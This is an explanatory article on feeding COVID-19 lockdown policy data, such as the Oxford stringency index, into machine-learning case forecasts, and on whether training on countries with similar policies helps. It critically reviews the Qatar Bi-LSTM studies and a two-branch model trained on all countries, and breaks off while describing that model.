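# Lockdown policies as inputs to machine-learning epidemic forecasts, and whether training on countries with similar policies helps

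## How lockdown policies become inputs to a case forecast

During the COVID-19 pandemic, between 2020 and 2022, governments closed schools and workplaces, banned gatherings and restricted travel. Epidemiologists call such measures non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) because they don't involve drugs or vaccines. Many of the researchers predicting how many people would test positive in the coming days and weeks used machine learning, which fits a flexible model to past records instead of following equations written by a scientist. Since the measures presumably affected the number of cases, it seemed natural to give the model a daily record of them as well. A variable that describes a measure, such as the level of school closure on a given day, is called a policy covariate.

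One country's data gives such a model little to learn from. Three years of daily records make about 1,100 rows, but adjacent days are nearly identical, and a government might change its school policy only a few times a year. Many researchers therefore trained on several countries at once, known as pooling, but they disagree about which countries to combine and how much those countries should share.

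### The forecasting task

A forecasting model takes the case counts from a recent period, such as the last 28 days, and predicts the counts for the days ahead. The number of days ahead is called the horizon. To train the model, the forecaster slides a 28-day window along the historical record. Each position of the window gives one example, with the 28 counts inside it as the input and the counts that followed as the correct output. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions are close to the correct outputs. The forecaster then tests the model on later dates not used in training.

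Adding one policy score per day raises the number of inputs from 28 to 56, and adding nine separate policy variables instead raises it to 280. The number of examples stays the same, and a model with many inputs and few examples easily learns patterns that occur in the data only by chance.

Some models predict the reproduction number, $R_t$, and work out the cases from that. $R_t$ is the average number of people infected by one case at time $t$; cases grow when it is above 1 and shrink when it is below. Nobody observes it directly. Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, compared three ways of estimating it on simulated epidemics and recommended this one for tracking an epidemic as it happens:

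$$R_t = \frac{I_t}{\sum_{s=1}^{t} I_{t-s}\,w_s}$$

Here $I_t$ is the number of new infections on day $t$, and $w_s$ is the probability that $s$ days separate one person's infection from that of someone they infect. The denominator adds up earlier infections, weighted by how infectious those people are today. If it comes to 100 and there are 120 new infections, $R_t$ is 1.2. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* reports that, in most of the 170 countries it covers, estimated $R_t$ fell below 1 in early 2020 only after major NPIs came in.

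The traditional tool of epidemic forecasting is the compartmental model, and its simplest version is SIR. It divides the population into susceptible, infectious and recovered fractions, $S$, $I$ and $R$, and moves people between them:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\beta SI,\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\beta SI-\gamma I,\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=\gamma I$$

The transmission rate $\beta$ combines how often people meet with how easily the virus passes between them, and $\gamma$ is the recovery rate, so an infection lasts $D=1/\gamma$ days on average. Infections grow when $\beta S$ exceeds $\gamma$, or equivalently when $R_t=\beta S D$ exceeds 1. (The common SEIR variant adds a group of people who are infected but not yet infectious.) A lockdown enters the model by lowering $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.25 a day, an infection lasts eight days and nearly everyone is susceptible, $R_t$ is about 2, and halving $\beta$ brings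 it down to about 1. A pure machine-learning model has no such equations, so it has to learn from data that restrictions slow an epidemic and that an epidemic runs out of people to infect. Hybrid models keep the equations and use machine learning to estimate $\beta$.

### Measuring the error

Papers on these forecasts often use three measures of error. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large errors more weight. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides the size of each error by the true count before averaging.

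| | True cases | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 100 | 110 | 135 |
| Day 2 | 200 | 180 | 235 |
| Day 3 | 400 | 460 | 435 |
| MAE | | 30 | 35 |
| RMSE | | 37.0 | 35.0 |
| MAPE | | 11.7% | 20.4% |

Forecast A has the lower MAE and MAPE but the higher RMSE, because it missed by 60 on the third day. So a claim that policy data "improved the forecast" can depend on the measure. The choice of measure matters even more when a model covers many countries. MAE and RMSE are in units of cases, so an average across countries mostly reflects the large ones. MAPE treats countries of different sizes alike, but it can be very large when there are few cases. Predicting 6 cases when there were 2 is an error of 200%, and MAPE is undefined on a day with no cases.

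### OxCGRT and the stringency index

Most of these models take their policy data from the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker (OxCGRT). *Variation in government responses to COVID-19* (Hale, Petherick and colleagues, 2023) describes the final version, which has daily values from 1 January 2020 to 31 December 2022 for 185 countries, and for states, provinces or cities in some of them. More than 1,500 trained volunteers coded the policies from government websites and news reports.

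Most of the codes are ordinal, so a higher number means a stricter measure, but the steps need not be equally large. School closing runs from 0 to 3. Level 0 means no measures, and level 1 means the government recommends closing, or schools are open but run very differently from before the pandemic. At level 2 the government requires some types of school to close, and at level 3 all of them. Limits on gatherings run from 0 to 4, where 1 means a limit above 1,000 people, 2 a limit of 101 to 1,000, 3 a limit of 11 to 100, and 4 a limit of ten or fewer. Coders entered each measure on the day it took effect rather than the day it was announced.

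Where rules differed within a country, coders recorded the strictest one and added a flag: 1 if the measure was general, meaning that it applied everywhere, and 0 if it was targeted at one area. A targeted measure loses half a point when the codes become scores. For indicator $j$ on day $t$ the score is

$$I_{j,t}=100\times\frac{v_{j,t}-0.5\,(F_j-f_{j,t})}{N_j}$$

where $v_{j,t}$ is the recorded level, $N_j$ the highest possible level, $f_{j,t}$ the flag, and $F_j$ is 1 for indicators that have a flag and 0 for those that don't. An indicator at level 0 simply scores 0. (The prose of the 2023 paper has the half-point rule backwards; its formula and worked example are right.) Closing every school in a single city thus scores $100\times 2.5/3$, or 83.3, for the whole country, while closing only the secondary schools nationwide scores 66.7. For a large federation, the national series may mostly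 describe its strictest corner.

The stringency index is the plain average of nine such scores:

$$\text{Stringency}_t=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{j=1}^{9} I_{j,t}$$

Eight of the nine indicators cover containment: school closing, workplace closing, cancelled public events, limits on gatherings, closed public transport, stay-at-home orders, limits on internal movement, and international travel controls. The ninth covers public information campaigns. In Hale and colleagues' worked example, the nine scores are 66.67, 0, 75, 37.5, 0, 16.67, 50, 75 and 75, and the index is their average, 43.98.

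Averaging loses much of the information about which policies a country chose. A country that closes every school and does nothing else scores 100/9, or about 11, and so does a country that leaves everything open but runs a full national information campaign. A model given only the index cannot distinguish the two, though few people would expect the same epidemic in both. The index also excludes masks, testing, contact tracing and vaccination, so a government that relied on those gets a low score.

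*A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies (Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker)*, by Hale, Angrist and colleagues, describes the index as a convenient "prix fixe menu" and recommends that users choose policy measures "a la carte" to suit their question. The index, which is an average of the individual policy codes, correlated at 0.98 with scores from a statistical model that treats strictness as a hidden quantity behind those codes. This is good evidence that the index summarises how strict a government was overall, but not that equal strictness has an equal effect on infections.

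Other limits lie in the codes themselves, and a forecaster who uses separate indicators inherits them too:

- The codes cover rules and leave out enforcement and compliance. In spring 2020 Britain and France had the same code for staying at home, but only the French had to fill in a form before going out.
- Some of the coding is a matter of judgement. When two volunteers coded the same item independently, they agreed 66.54% of the time, and the line between levels 0 and 1 is especially blurred.
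- Missing entries count as zero in the index. Ma, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to a high COVID-19 response level and timing*, treated any sudden dip of a day or two as a gap in the data and smoothed it away with a moving average.
- Some countries had looser rules for vaccinated people. The summary series uses whichever rule applied to the majority, so a code can fall on the day that vaccination passes 50% although the government changed nothing.

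The published policy history also includes later revisions. Reviewers changed about 11% of the national data points, and in November 2020 the project broadened the definition of level 1 for schools and recoded earlier entries to match. A researcher who uses the finished file to test a forecast for April 2020 therefore has slightly better policy data than a forecaster had at the time.

### The forms a policy input can take

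The simplest choice is to use only the stringency index, which is one number a day. Having a single policy input is an advantage when the dataset is small.

A forecaster can instead enter the indicators separately, so that the model can weight school closing differently from an information campaign. Keeping the ordinal codes as numbers assumes that the step from 1 to 2 matters as much as the step from 2 to 3, but recoding them can avoid this assumption. Liu, Morgenstern and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions on SARS-CoV-2 transmission across 130 countries*, recoded each indicator as yes or no in two ways, one for whether the government had any measure in place and one for whether the measure was at its maximum level. The choice affected their results, as limits on gatherings were strongly associated with lower $R_t$ only at the maximum level.

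Some evidence from outside epidemiology suggests that the index's equal steps and equal weights are both wrong. *Differential impact of government lockdown policies on reducing air pollution levels* (Schneider, Masselot and colleagues, 2022) related OxCGRT data to air quality in 47 European cities. Nitrogen dioxide, which comes largely from traffic, fell disproportionately at very strict levels, and it fell more with school and workplace closures, limits on gatherings and stay-at-home orders than with other measures. Traffic is only a rough stand-in for human contact, but a one-point rise in the index evidently did not change behaviour by the same amount everywhere on the scale.

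Separate indicators also pose a problem because governments adopted many measures together. Most countries moved to a high level of response within about two weeks in mid-March 2020. When Liu and colleagues grouped 13 types of measure by timing, counting a measure as present at any level, all 13 fell into two clusters. If schools and workplaces close on the same day everywhere, no model can separate the effects of the two closures. This may do little harm to a forecast as long as the measures keep changing together, but it is a much bigger problem for estimating the effect of closing only the schools.

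A third kind of input is elapsed time, such as the number of days since a measure began. This lets the model treat the first week of a stay-at-home order differently from the tenth, which is useful if compliance fades. Ma and colleagues used a related variable, the number of days from a country's first reported case until its stringency index passed 80. Across 148 countries in early 2020, a delay one day shorter was associated with daily cases peaking 0.65 days earlier.

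Whichever form the forecaster chooses, the timing needs care, because a measure affects the case count only after a delay. Someone infected the day before a lockdown feels ill some days later, may wait before seeking a test, and enters the statistics only after the laboratory processes the test and the health authority reports it. *Relaxing restrictions at the pace of vaccination increases freedom* gives figures for Germany, where laboratories returned half of the results the day after the test, 30% on the second day and 10% on the third, and reporting took another day. If the remaining results are counted as arriving on day four, the average time from swab to database is 2.8 days. Case counts in the first week of a lockdown therefore mostly reflect infections from the week before.

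For this reason forecasters use lagged values, meaning the policy level some days earlier. The number of days has to be estimated from data. In England in 2021, *Trends in SARS-CoV-2 infection prevalence during England's roadmap out of lockdown* found that the reproduction number changed about 8 days (7 to 10) after the restrictions did. That estimate comes from a survey of infection prevalence, so reported cases would probably lag further. Liu and colleagues compared the fit of every lag from 1 to 21 days and found that the best-fitting lags were longest in East Asia and the Pacific, at 5 to 10 days. A machine-learning model can also take all the policy levels in the past window and learn which lags are useful, but this requires more inputs.

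The other approach is to correct the case data and leave the policy dates unchanged. Cases are reported some time after infection, and the delay varies. *Meta-analysis of the severe acute respiratory syndrome coronavirus 2 serial intervals* describes a quick correction, which is to estimate $R_t$ from the reported cases and shift the estimates back in time. A more thorough method is deconvolution, which uses the distribution of delays to reconstruct the likely infection dates. *Geographical Variation in SARS-CoV-2 Transmission Potential in Massachusetts* does this before comparing $R_t$ with the dates of state policies. Gostic and colleagues warn against subtracting a randomly drawn delay from each case's report date, because this can introduce its own bias. These methods help little with the most recent days, which a forecast relies on most. *A renewal-equation approach to estimating Rt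 and infectious disease case counts* explains that the latest infections have not yet been reported, so taking the counts at face value understates how fast an outbreak is growing.

### Three uses of a trained model

The lag also determines how much a forecaster needs to know about future policy. If a measure takes ten days to affect reported cases, a 7-day forecast depends only on measures already in force. A 28-day forecast also depends on policy over the next 18 days, which nobody knows yet.

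If a model's data stop on 1 October, with schools at level 1, and the government closes all schools on 8 October, the forecaster can supply policy levels only up to 1 October. This is a forecast from past policy only, and a health ministry could have had it on 1 October. The model still makes some allowance for new measures. If governments in the training data usually tightened restrictions when cases rose, the pattern it learned already includes the typical effect of that tightening.

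A researcher looking back can instead give the model the policies later adopted, with level 3 from 8 October. This is a fair test of whether the model links policy to cases correctly, but it uses information that did not exist on 1 October, so the measured error is likely to be lower than the model's error in live forecasting. Published errors from the two kinds of forecast are not comparable, even for the same country and horizon.

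The forecaster can also enter a policy path that never happened, such as schools staying at level 1 all month, and read the output as the result of that policy. These what-if queries interest governments most and are the hardest use to check, because there are no case counts for a policy that was not followed. A low error on the real October is only weak evidence that a what-if forecast is right. Governments impose measures in response to cases, and this confounding can produce a model that forecasts cases accurately but estimates the measures' effects incorrectly.

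### Kinds of pooling

A model can use lockdown policies in any of these three ways, however its training countries were chosen. In single-country training, the model learns only from the country it forecasts. In clustered pooling, the researcher groups countries by similarity and trains one model per group, as in a set of studies on Qatar that looked for countries with similar lockdown policies. A global model has the same parameters for every country in the data. In partial pooling, each country has its own parameters, but the fitting procedure pulls them towards values shared by all countries.

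Partial pooling is the least intuitive of these, and a formula helps. Let $\theta_c$ be the effect of school closing in country $c$, and suppose that

$$\theta_c \sim \text{Normal}(\mu,\tau^2)$$

where $\mu$ is the average effect across countries and $\tau$ is how much countries differ. If $\tau$ is close to zero, every country gets the same effect, as in a global model. If $\tau$ is very large, each country is on its own, as in single-country training. The data help to set $\tau$, and a country with few observations ends up nearer to $\mu$ than one with many. Models can also mix these arrangements. The regression that Liu and colleagues used gives each country its own baseline level of $R_t$ but a single set of policy effects for all 130, so it lets countries differ in how fast the virus spreads and not in how they respond to a lockdown.

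## The case for training on countries with similar policies

In the summer of 2020, a forecaster training on a single country had fewer than 200 days of data. A flexible model trained on so few examples tends to overfit, or learn chance patterns. *Examining Deep Learning Models with Multiple Data Sources for COVID-19 Forecasting* (2020) gives this as the reason not to fit a separate deep-learning model to each region. Other countries supply more examples, but a country whose epidemic works differently also supplies misleading ones. This is a trade-off between variance, the error from having too few data, and bias, the error from using data that don't represent the target country. Adding data from countries that resemble the target should reduce variance with the least added bias.

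Lockdown policy is a reasonable way to judge how similar two countries are. The virus spreads when people meet, and governments imposed lockdowns to reduce that contact. If two governments closed schools and workplaces at the same stage of their outbreaks, contact probably fell at about the same point in each, so one country's case counts should help a model predict the other's. Governments that acted equally fast may also be alike in ways that no dataset records, such as how seriously officials took the early reports.

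A single model for the whole world can't use such similarities directly. *Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models* (2023) argues that, in forecasting generally, global models often beat models fitted to one series but ignore groups of series that behave alike, and that fitting one model per group would be better. *Forecasting Covid-19 Dynamics in Brazil* applies the same reasoning by grouping countries before training, so that the forecast for a Brazilian state would not draw on a country with totally different dynamics.

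The evidence that similar policies and similar epidemics go together is mixed. *Dynamical clustering of U.S. states reveals four distinct infection patterns* (2021) sorted the states into four groups by their infection curves alone, and the groups also differed in policy. Average stringency was highest in the Northeast and lowest in the Midwest throughout, although the Midwestern group was not clearly separate from the two groups in between. In spring 2020, however, all four groups reached peak stringency at around the same time, in April, while only some of the states had a strong first wave.

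### How Qatar came to be grouped with sixteen other countries

Ben Said, Erradi and colleagues at Qatar University applied this idea in *A deep-learning model for evaluating and predicting the impact of lockdown policies* (2020). They described each country by two kinds of feature. The first was the number of days between the first reported case and each of five measures (school closing, workplace closing, limits on gatherings, public transport shutdown and border closing). The second was $R_t$ averaged over each two-week period, which they took as a sign of how well the policy was working.

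They estimated $R_t$ with a Bayesian method, which begins by treating every value of $R_t$ as equally plausible and then uses the daily case counts $k$ to make some values more plausible than others:

$$P(R_t \mid k_{t-m},\dots,k_t)\;\propto\;\prod_{i=t-m}^{t}P(k_i\mid R_t)$$

The right-hand side is the probability of seeing the counts of the last few days if the reproduction number were $R_t$. The product goes back only $m$ days because, if it went back to the start of the epidemic, a long early stretch of growth would keep the estimate above 1 well after cases had begun to fall.

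The team then grouped the countries with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It treats each country as a point whose coordinates are its features. The algorithm places $K$ centres at random, assigns every country to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. In doing so it tries to make this sum small:

$$J=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\sum_{x_i\in c_k}\lVert x_i-m_k\rVert^2$$

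Here $x_i$ is a country, $c_k$ is a group and $m_k$ is the group's centre, so $J$ measures how spread out the groups are.

The user has to choose $K$. Minimizing $J$ doesn't work, because $J$ reaches zero when every country is its own group. The elbow method instead plots $J$ against $K$ and picks the point where the curve bends, after which extra groups reduce $J$ only slightly. Ben Said and colleagues put the bend at $K=10$. When the curve is smooth, people can easily disagree about where it bends.

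K-means is also sensitive to units, which affects what "similar policies" means here. A ten-day gap in the timing of one closure adds 100 to the squared distance between two countries, while a gap of 0.5 in $R_t$ adds 0.25. Ben Said and colleagues don't mention rescaling their features. If they didn't rescale them, the five policy timings determined the groups almost entirely. If they did, $R_t$ probably counted for more than policy, because their data, from 15 February to 31 July 2020, would give twelve fortnightly averages of $R_t$ compared with only five timings.

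Qatar's group included Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Benin, Croatia, Georgia, Indonesia, Italy, Kuwait, Lebanon, Mexico, Mozambique, Norway, Oman, Pakistan, Romania and Seychelles. Their average $R_t$ was 1.1, which the authors read as a sign that the virus was almost contained, although infections still grow when $R_t$ is above 1. Norway and Mozambique are surprising matches for Qatar, which could count for or against the method, since clustering is meant to find resemblances that geography and wealth don't reveal. But Indonesia has more than 2,000 times as many people as Seychelles, and the authors don't explain how they put the two countries' daily counts on a common scale. Without such a step, the largest countries would dominate the training.

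### The two-pathway network

The forecasting model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of neural network for sequences. An LSTM reads the days in its input window one at a time and carries two sets of numbers from each day to the next: a memory $C$ and an output $h$. Three "gates", whose values lie between 0 and 1, control the memory. The forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old memory to keep, the input gate $i$ how much new information to add, and the output gate $o$ how much of the memory to pass on:

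$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t&=\sigma(W_f[h_{t-1},x_t]+b_f)\\
i_t&=\sigma(W_i[h_{t-1},x_t]+b_i)\\
o_t&=\sigma(W_o[h_{t-1},x_t]+b_o)\\
\hat C_t&=\tanh(W_C[h_{t-1},x_t]+b_C)\\
C_t&=f_t\odot C_{t-1}+i_t\odot\hat C_t\\
h_t&=o_t\odot\tanh(C_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The input for day $t$ is $x_t$, and $\hat C_t$ is the candidate for new memory. Training sets the weights $W$ and $b$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\tanh$ maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. If one element of the old memory is 0.5, its forget gate is 0.8, the candidate is 0.6 and the input gate is 0.5, then the new memory is $0.8\times0.5+0.5\times0.6=0.7$. When a forget gate stays near 1, the network can keep information for many days, such as a school closure early in the window.

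A bidirectional LSTM (Bi-LSTM) adds a second LSTM that processes the same window of past days in reverse, and the next layer receives both outputs. The backward pass doesn't give the model any information about the future, because both passes use only the days in that window.

Ben Said and colleagues used a network with two pathways. One passes the daily case counts through two Bi-LSTM layers, and the other passes the daily levels of the five measures, on the same scales as OxCGRT, through two ordinary LSTM layers. Each pathway ends in a dense (fully connected) layer. The network then joins the two results and passes them through two more dense layers to predict the next day's case count. Case counts fluctuate from day to day while policy codes can stay the same for weeks, so it makes sense to process them separately before combining them.

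### Results for August 2020

The team tested the model on Qatar in August 2020, with forecasts from 15 August onwards. They also ran two ablations, one with the network trained on Qatar alone and one without the lockdown data.

| Model | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 28 | 21 |
| Qatar data only | 129 | 108 |
| No lockdown data | 197 | 161 |

On these figures, training on the whole group cut the RMSE by 78%, and including the lockdown data cut it by 86%. The forecast from Qatar's data alone swung sharply up and down, as one would expect from an overfitted model. The forecast without lockdown data fell continuously.

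The gains are suspiciously large. Qatar reported 235 cases on 31 July. If the counts in late August were similar, predicting zero every day would have given an RMSE of about 235, not much worse than the 197 of the model without lockdown data. That model still received recent case counts, and when cases are fairly steady, repeating the latest count can give a good next-day forecast. Something besides the missing lockdown data therefore probably hurt the model. Training may have failed, or the network may have run on its own predictions from 15 August instead of the true counts, which would explain the continuous fall. The paper doesn't specify which inputs the network received from that date. If it ran on its own predictions, the forecast horizon reached 17 days by the end of the month, and the test was harder than "next-day prediction" suggests.

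In the same paper, Ben Said and colleagues ran what-if queries for the first week of September, when Qatar had just entered the fourth phase of its reopening, with schools and public transport partly open and workplaces at 80% of capacity. They lifted the restrictions on one sector at a time in the model's inputs and left the others at their real levels. With schools fully open, predicted cases fluctuated until 3 September and then rose steadily, while the real count stayed almost flat. With the borders fully open, predicted cases grew exponentially to more than 350 a day, over 100 above the real figure. Opening workplaces or public transport or lifting the limits on gatherings made little difference to the predictions.

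The authors concluded that schools and borders were the key restrictions. The timing makes this hard to believe, and a forecasting model's response to a changed input may not show cause and effect anyway. Someone infected at school on 1 September would usually not appear in the statistics by 4 September. The network had presumably learned that high case counts go with certain policy levels, and it raised its forecast as soon as the levels changed.

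### Grouping by wealth and demography instead

The team's other study, *Predicting COVID-19 cases using bidirectional LSTM on multivariate time series* (Ben Said, Erradi and colleagues, 2021), grouped countries by age structure, population and density, share of people in cities, GDP per person, hospitals per 1,000 people and death rates from lung disease, instead of by policy. The elbow method gave $K=43$ clusters, and Qatar's contained only Qatar, Oman, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Only Oman and Bahrain are also on the 2020 list. The model still used lockdown measures as inputs, with the same five codes.

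Countries that are alike in this sense may have had different policies. One group contained Belgium, Canada, Finland, Sweden and the UK, although Sweden's government at first relied on non-binding recommendations. The study therefore tests whether training on similar countries helps, but it provides little evidence about the effect of similar policies.

The model predicted the next day's cumulative total from the previous six days. The team compared it with ordinary LSTMs and simple statistical methods, including ARIMA, which forecasts a series from its own recent values and errors.

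| Model | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM, group data, lockdown data | 245.1 | 176.0 |
| Bi-LSTM, Qatar only, lockdown data | 258.2 | 175.2 |
| Bi-LSTM, group data, no lockdown data | 389.6 | 321.9 |
| LSTM, group data, lockdown data | 373.0 | 325.6 |
| LSTM, group data, no lockdown data | 380.2 | 349.0 |
| Six-day moving average | 1,356.5 | 1,287.4 |
| ARIMA | 2,109.1 | 2,099.8 |

(The paper's formula for the MAE divides each error by the true count, but values like these only make sense in cases.)

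Adding the three extra countries lowered the RMSE by 5% but raised the MAE very slightly. The paper presents this as a gain, citing the RMSE and a measure of overall bias. The gain is far smaller than in the 2020 study, though the two studies differ in their target, the size of Qatar's group and how they formed it.

Lockdown data appear to help much more, with an RMSE of 390 without them and 245 with them, a 37% improvement. But the ordinary LSTM, a closely related design, gained only 2% from the same data. If policy records carried a lot of information about the next day's total, the ordinary LSTM should have been able to use at least some of it. The difference between the two gains may have more to do with how well each network happened to train than with the data.

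The full model's error of 245 is better judged against one day's growth than against the cumulative total, which had passed 110,000 by the end of July 2020. The 2021 paper gives the test period as December 2020, when Qatar had around 200 new cases a day. Using today's total as tomorrow's forecast would have missed by about 200, less than the full model's error. Adding today's increase to today's total would have done better still, because the error would be only the difference between two successive daily counts.

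The test period may have been July 2020 rather than December, however. Ben Said, Erradi and colleagues (2020) had posted a preprint of the study under the same title, with data ending on 31 July 2020, and its two error tables are identical to those from 2021. A rough check using the moving average also favours July. The average of the last six totals lags the next day's total by 3.5 days of growth, so an MAE of 1,287 implies about 370 new cases a day, which fits July, when daily cases were falling towards 235, better than December. If the test period was July, the full model did beat a forecast of no change, though it probably still lost to one that repeated the latest increase. Even at 370 cases a day, ARIMA's error of 2,109 would be almost six days of growth, which is implausible for a next-day forecast updated daily. ARIMA may have had to predict much further ahead than the networks did.

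### What the two designs leave open

Both studies test on a single country, but the accuracy of this kind of model varies widely between countries. In *A novel bidirectional LSTM deep learning approach for COVID-19 forecasting*, Aung, Pang and colleagues (2023) fitted a Bi-LSTM with policy inputs separately to each of 190 countries and forecast 14 days ahead, for dates in January 2021. The median MAE was 157 cases a day, but the middle half of the countries ranged from 26 to 666. Country size explains much of that range. Among the 84 countries with more than 10,000 cases in the test period, the median error in total cases was 33%, but it was below 18% in a quarter of them and above 59% in another quarter. A success in Qatar may therefore not carry over to other countries. ARIMA had a lower median MAE, 130, which is consistent with the complaint that one country's data can't support a model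 with so many inputs.

The tests were also short. The August forecasts cover about two weeks and stop just before the fourth phase of reopening. They don't show whether training on the group would have helped at the start of a wave, when forecasts are most useful and the experience of countries that had already been through one should be most valuable.

A one-day forecast is a poor test of policy data because infections are reported with a delay. The latest counts already reflect past measures, so a good next-day forecast hardly needs the policy record. The Qatar model probably didn't use its lockdown inputs to predict how yesterday's restrictions would change today's infections. Similar policies could plausibly matter for forecasts two or three weeks ahead, but neither study reports an error at a fixed horizon of that length.

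The 2020 clustering features also included $R_t$, an outcome of the epidemic that policy only partly determines. Two countries with the same $R_t$ from fortnight to fortnight have similar epidemics almost by definition, whatever their governments did. If the sixteen countries helped, the reason may be that their case curves looked like Qatar's, which a forecaster could have found by correlating the curves, without any policy data. An easy test would have been to cluster again on the five timings alone and see whether the error stayed at 28.

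The most serious omission is a comparison with other groups of countries. The ablation compares training on 17 countries with training on one, so it changes both the amount and the similarity of the training data. A random-group control would separate the two effects. The forecaster would draw sixteen countries at random, train the same network on them together with Qatar, record the error, and repeat this perhaps a hundred times. If the policy group's error is lower than nearly all of the random groups' errors, similarity helped, but if it falls in the middle, any sixteen countries would have worked about as well. Ben Said and colleagues don't report this control in either study, nor do they report a model trained on all countries, which would show whether leaving out the other countries reduced the error.

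A control that groups countries at random would probably be hard to beat. *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) cites a result by the statisticians Montero-Manso and Hyndman that even random clustering can improve accuracy. Fitting a separate model to each group of series can capture more complicated behaviour than fitting a single model to all of them. A policy-based grouping that beats one global model might therefore do so only because the series were split.

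Forecasts also vary by chance, because a neural network starts from random weights and two training runs on the same data give different results. Komodromos, Malialis and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Country Learning for National Infectious Disease Forecasting Using European Data*, trained one type of network 15 times on the same case data from Cyprus and got an average MAE of 487 with a standard deviation of 109. They also compared training on correlated, uncorrelated and all countries, a comparison that is missing for Qatar, but they used only case data, without policies. Ben Said and colleagues give one figure per model, so the difference between 245 and 258 is probably too small to mean anything. The difference between 28 and 129 is less likely to be due to chance.

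Even with perfect controls, a model can't learn the effect of closing schools from countries that all closed them at the same point. The more closely a group's policies match, the less the policy inputs vary within it, and if the policies were identical, the inputs would be useless. The 2020 group keeps some variation because the clustering matched only how quickly each measure came in, so the countries could differ in how strict the measures were and how long they lasted. Training on similar countries may therefore improve forecasts under present policies but make the model worse at predicting what would happen under different ones.

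### Later groupings by policy

The idea seems to have had little direct follow-up in forecasting. Researchers went on clustering countries by policy, but for other purposes.

Desvars-Larrive, Dervic and colleagues (2020), in *A structured open dataset of government interventions in response to COVID-19*, clustered 56 countries by the number and timing of their mandatory measures. They counted a measure as anticipatory if it came before the tenth reported case, early if it came between the 10th and the 200th, and late after that. The elbow method gave eight groups, which accounted for 82.8% of the variance. Their features don't include $R_t$, so the groups come closer to reflecting similar policies, although the timing categories still depend on case counts. They didn't use the groups to forecast.

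In *The global response to the pandemic*, Gauffin, Östergren and Cederström (2025) used the full OxCGRT record to follow 16 policies in 177 countries for 1,000 days from each country's first case. They grouped the countries with a version of k-means that compares whole trajectories. After comparing two to six groups on five numerical criteria, they settled on four strategies: sustained containment, a flexible approach with more income support and testing, strict measures that were gradually relaxed, and minimal reaction.

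The sustained containment group covers about 73% of the world's population and includes both China and the United States, which weakens the premise that countries with similar responses have similar epidemics. China held to its zero-COVID policy until December 2022, while the United States had repeated large waves. Countries can evidently have broadly similar policy codes for nearly three years and still have very different case curves, perhaps because the codes omit enforcement. A forecaster who trained one model on this group would be combining some of the least similar epidemics in the data.

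Gauffin and colleagues chose not to compare the groups' health outcomes, partly because governments react to the course of the epidemic and partly because the same policy can have different consequences in different settings. Both reasons also apply to forecasting. Two countries may share a policy history because their outbreaks were similar, in which case matching them by policy is an indirect way of matching their case curves. The same policies may also affect their outbreaks differently.

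Forecasters who did group countries mostly grouped them by something other than policy. *Real-time Prediction of the Daily Incidence of COVID-19 in 215 Countries* describes one model for each of eight groups. The groups were based on case trends and on how much each input mattered in a preliminary model. The largest group had 150 members, and three groups had only one. The model for a country alone in its group is trained only on that country's data, and unusual countries may well be the ones that most need data from others.

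*Transfer-recursive-ensemble learning for multi-day COVID-19 prediction in India using recurrent neural networks* takes the opposite approach to the Qatar studies. The model was first trained on countries chosen for their different circumstances, climates and control measures, then applied to India. The reasoning was that India could learn from the experience of countries already affected, and a varied set offers more kinds of experience than a uniform one.

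## The case for one model trained on all countries

Grouping countries by policy removes much of the variation a model needs to learn what policies do. Training one model on every country with usable data instead includes as many different responses to the virus as possible.

The main argument for training one model on all countries is that the same wave reached them at different times. Italy reported no more than three cases a day until 22 February 2020, and by then China had weeks of records of an outbreak and a lockdown. Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues (2020), in *From Prediction to Prescription*, saw this lag as a chance to "front-run" the epidemic. Other countries are also the only source of examples of events that a country hasn't been through yet. A country in its first lockdown has no data on what happens when its own schools reopen, but another country may have data from its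 reopening.

Countries further ahead may have reacted differently, and policy inputs let a model account for this. Suppose cases have grown by 10% a day for three weeks in two countries. One then closes its schools and workplaces and growth falls to 2%, while the other does nothing and growth stays at 10%. A model that receives only case counts has identical inputs for both countries, so its forecast must be wrong for at least one of them. If it also receives the policy records, the inputs differ and it can fit both. On this view, leaving Sweden out of a European training set because its policies were unusual would discard some of the most useful examples.

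This argument assumes that a given set of measures has roughly the same effect everywhere, at least after accounting for how fast cases have been growing. The policy inputs can account for differences in what governments did, but not for differences in how populations reacted to the same rules.

### A network with one branch for cases and one for policies

Miikkulainen and colleagues, at the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin, built a model on this principle, and the model later became the baseline for an international competition. Its policy inputs are the daily levels of the eight containment measures in OxCGRT.

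A model for all countries has to put large and small ones on a common scale, and the team did this by predicting growth instead of cases. Let $x_n$ be the new cases on day $n$, $z_n$ the average over the seven days ending on day $n$, $y_n$ the total recorded so far and $P$ the population. The growth factor is

$$\rho_n=\frac{z_n}{z_{n-1}}\cdot\frac{P}{P-y_{n-1}}$$

The first fraction compares the seven-day average with the day before, so 1.05 means growth of 5% a day. The second corrects for people who have already had the virus, so that the network doesn't need to learn from data that an epidemic runs out of people to infect. The correction assumes that everyone who recovers is immune. It also counts only recorded cases, so it is too small wherever many infections went unrecorded. (The paper writes the growth factor as $R$, but it is a daily ratio and not the reproduction number.)

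The network has two branches, each with an LSTM layer of 32 units. The case branch reads the last 21 growth factors and returns a number $h$, which can't be negative. The policy branch reads the eight policy levels on each of the last 21 days, 168 numbers in all, and returns a number $q$ between 0 and 1. The prediction is

$$\hat\rho_n=(1-q)\times h$$

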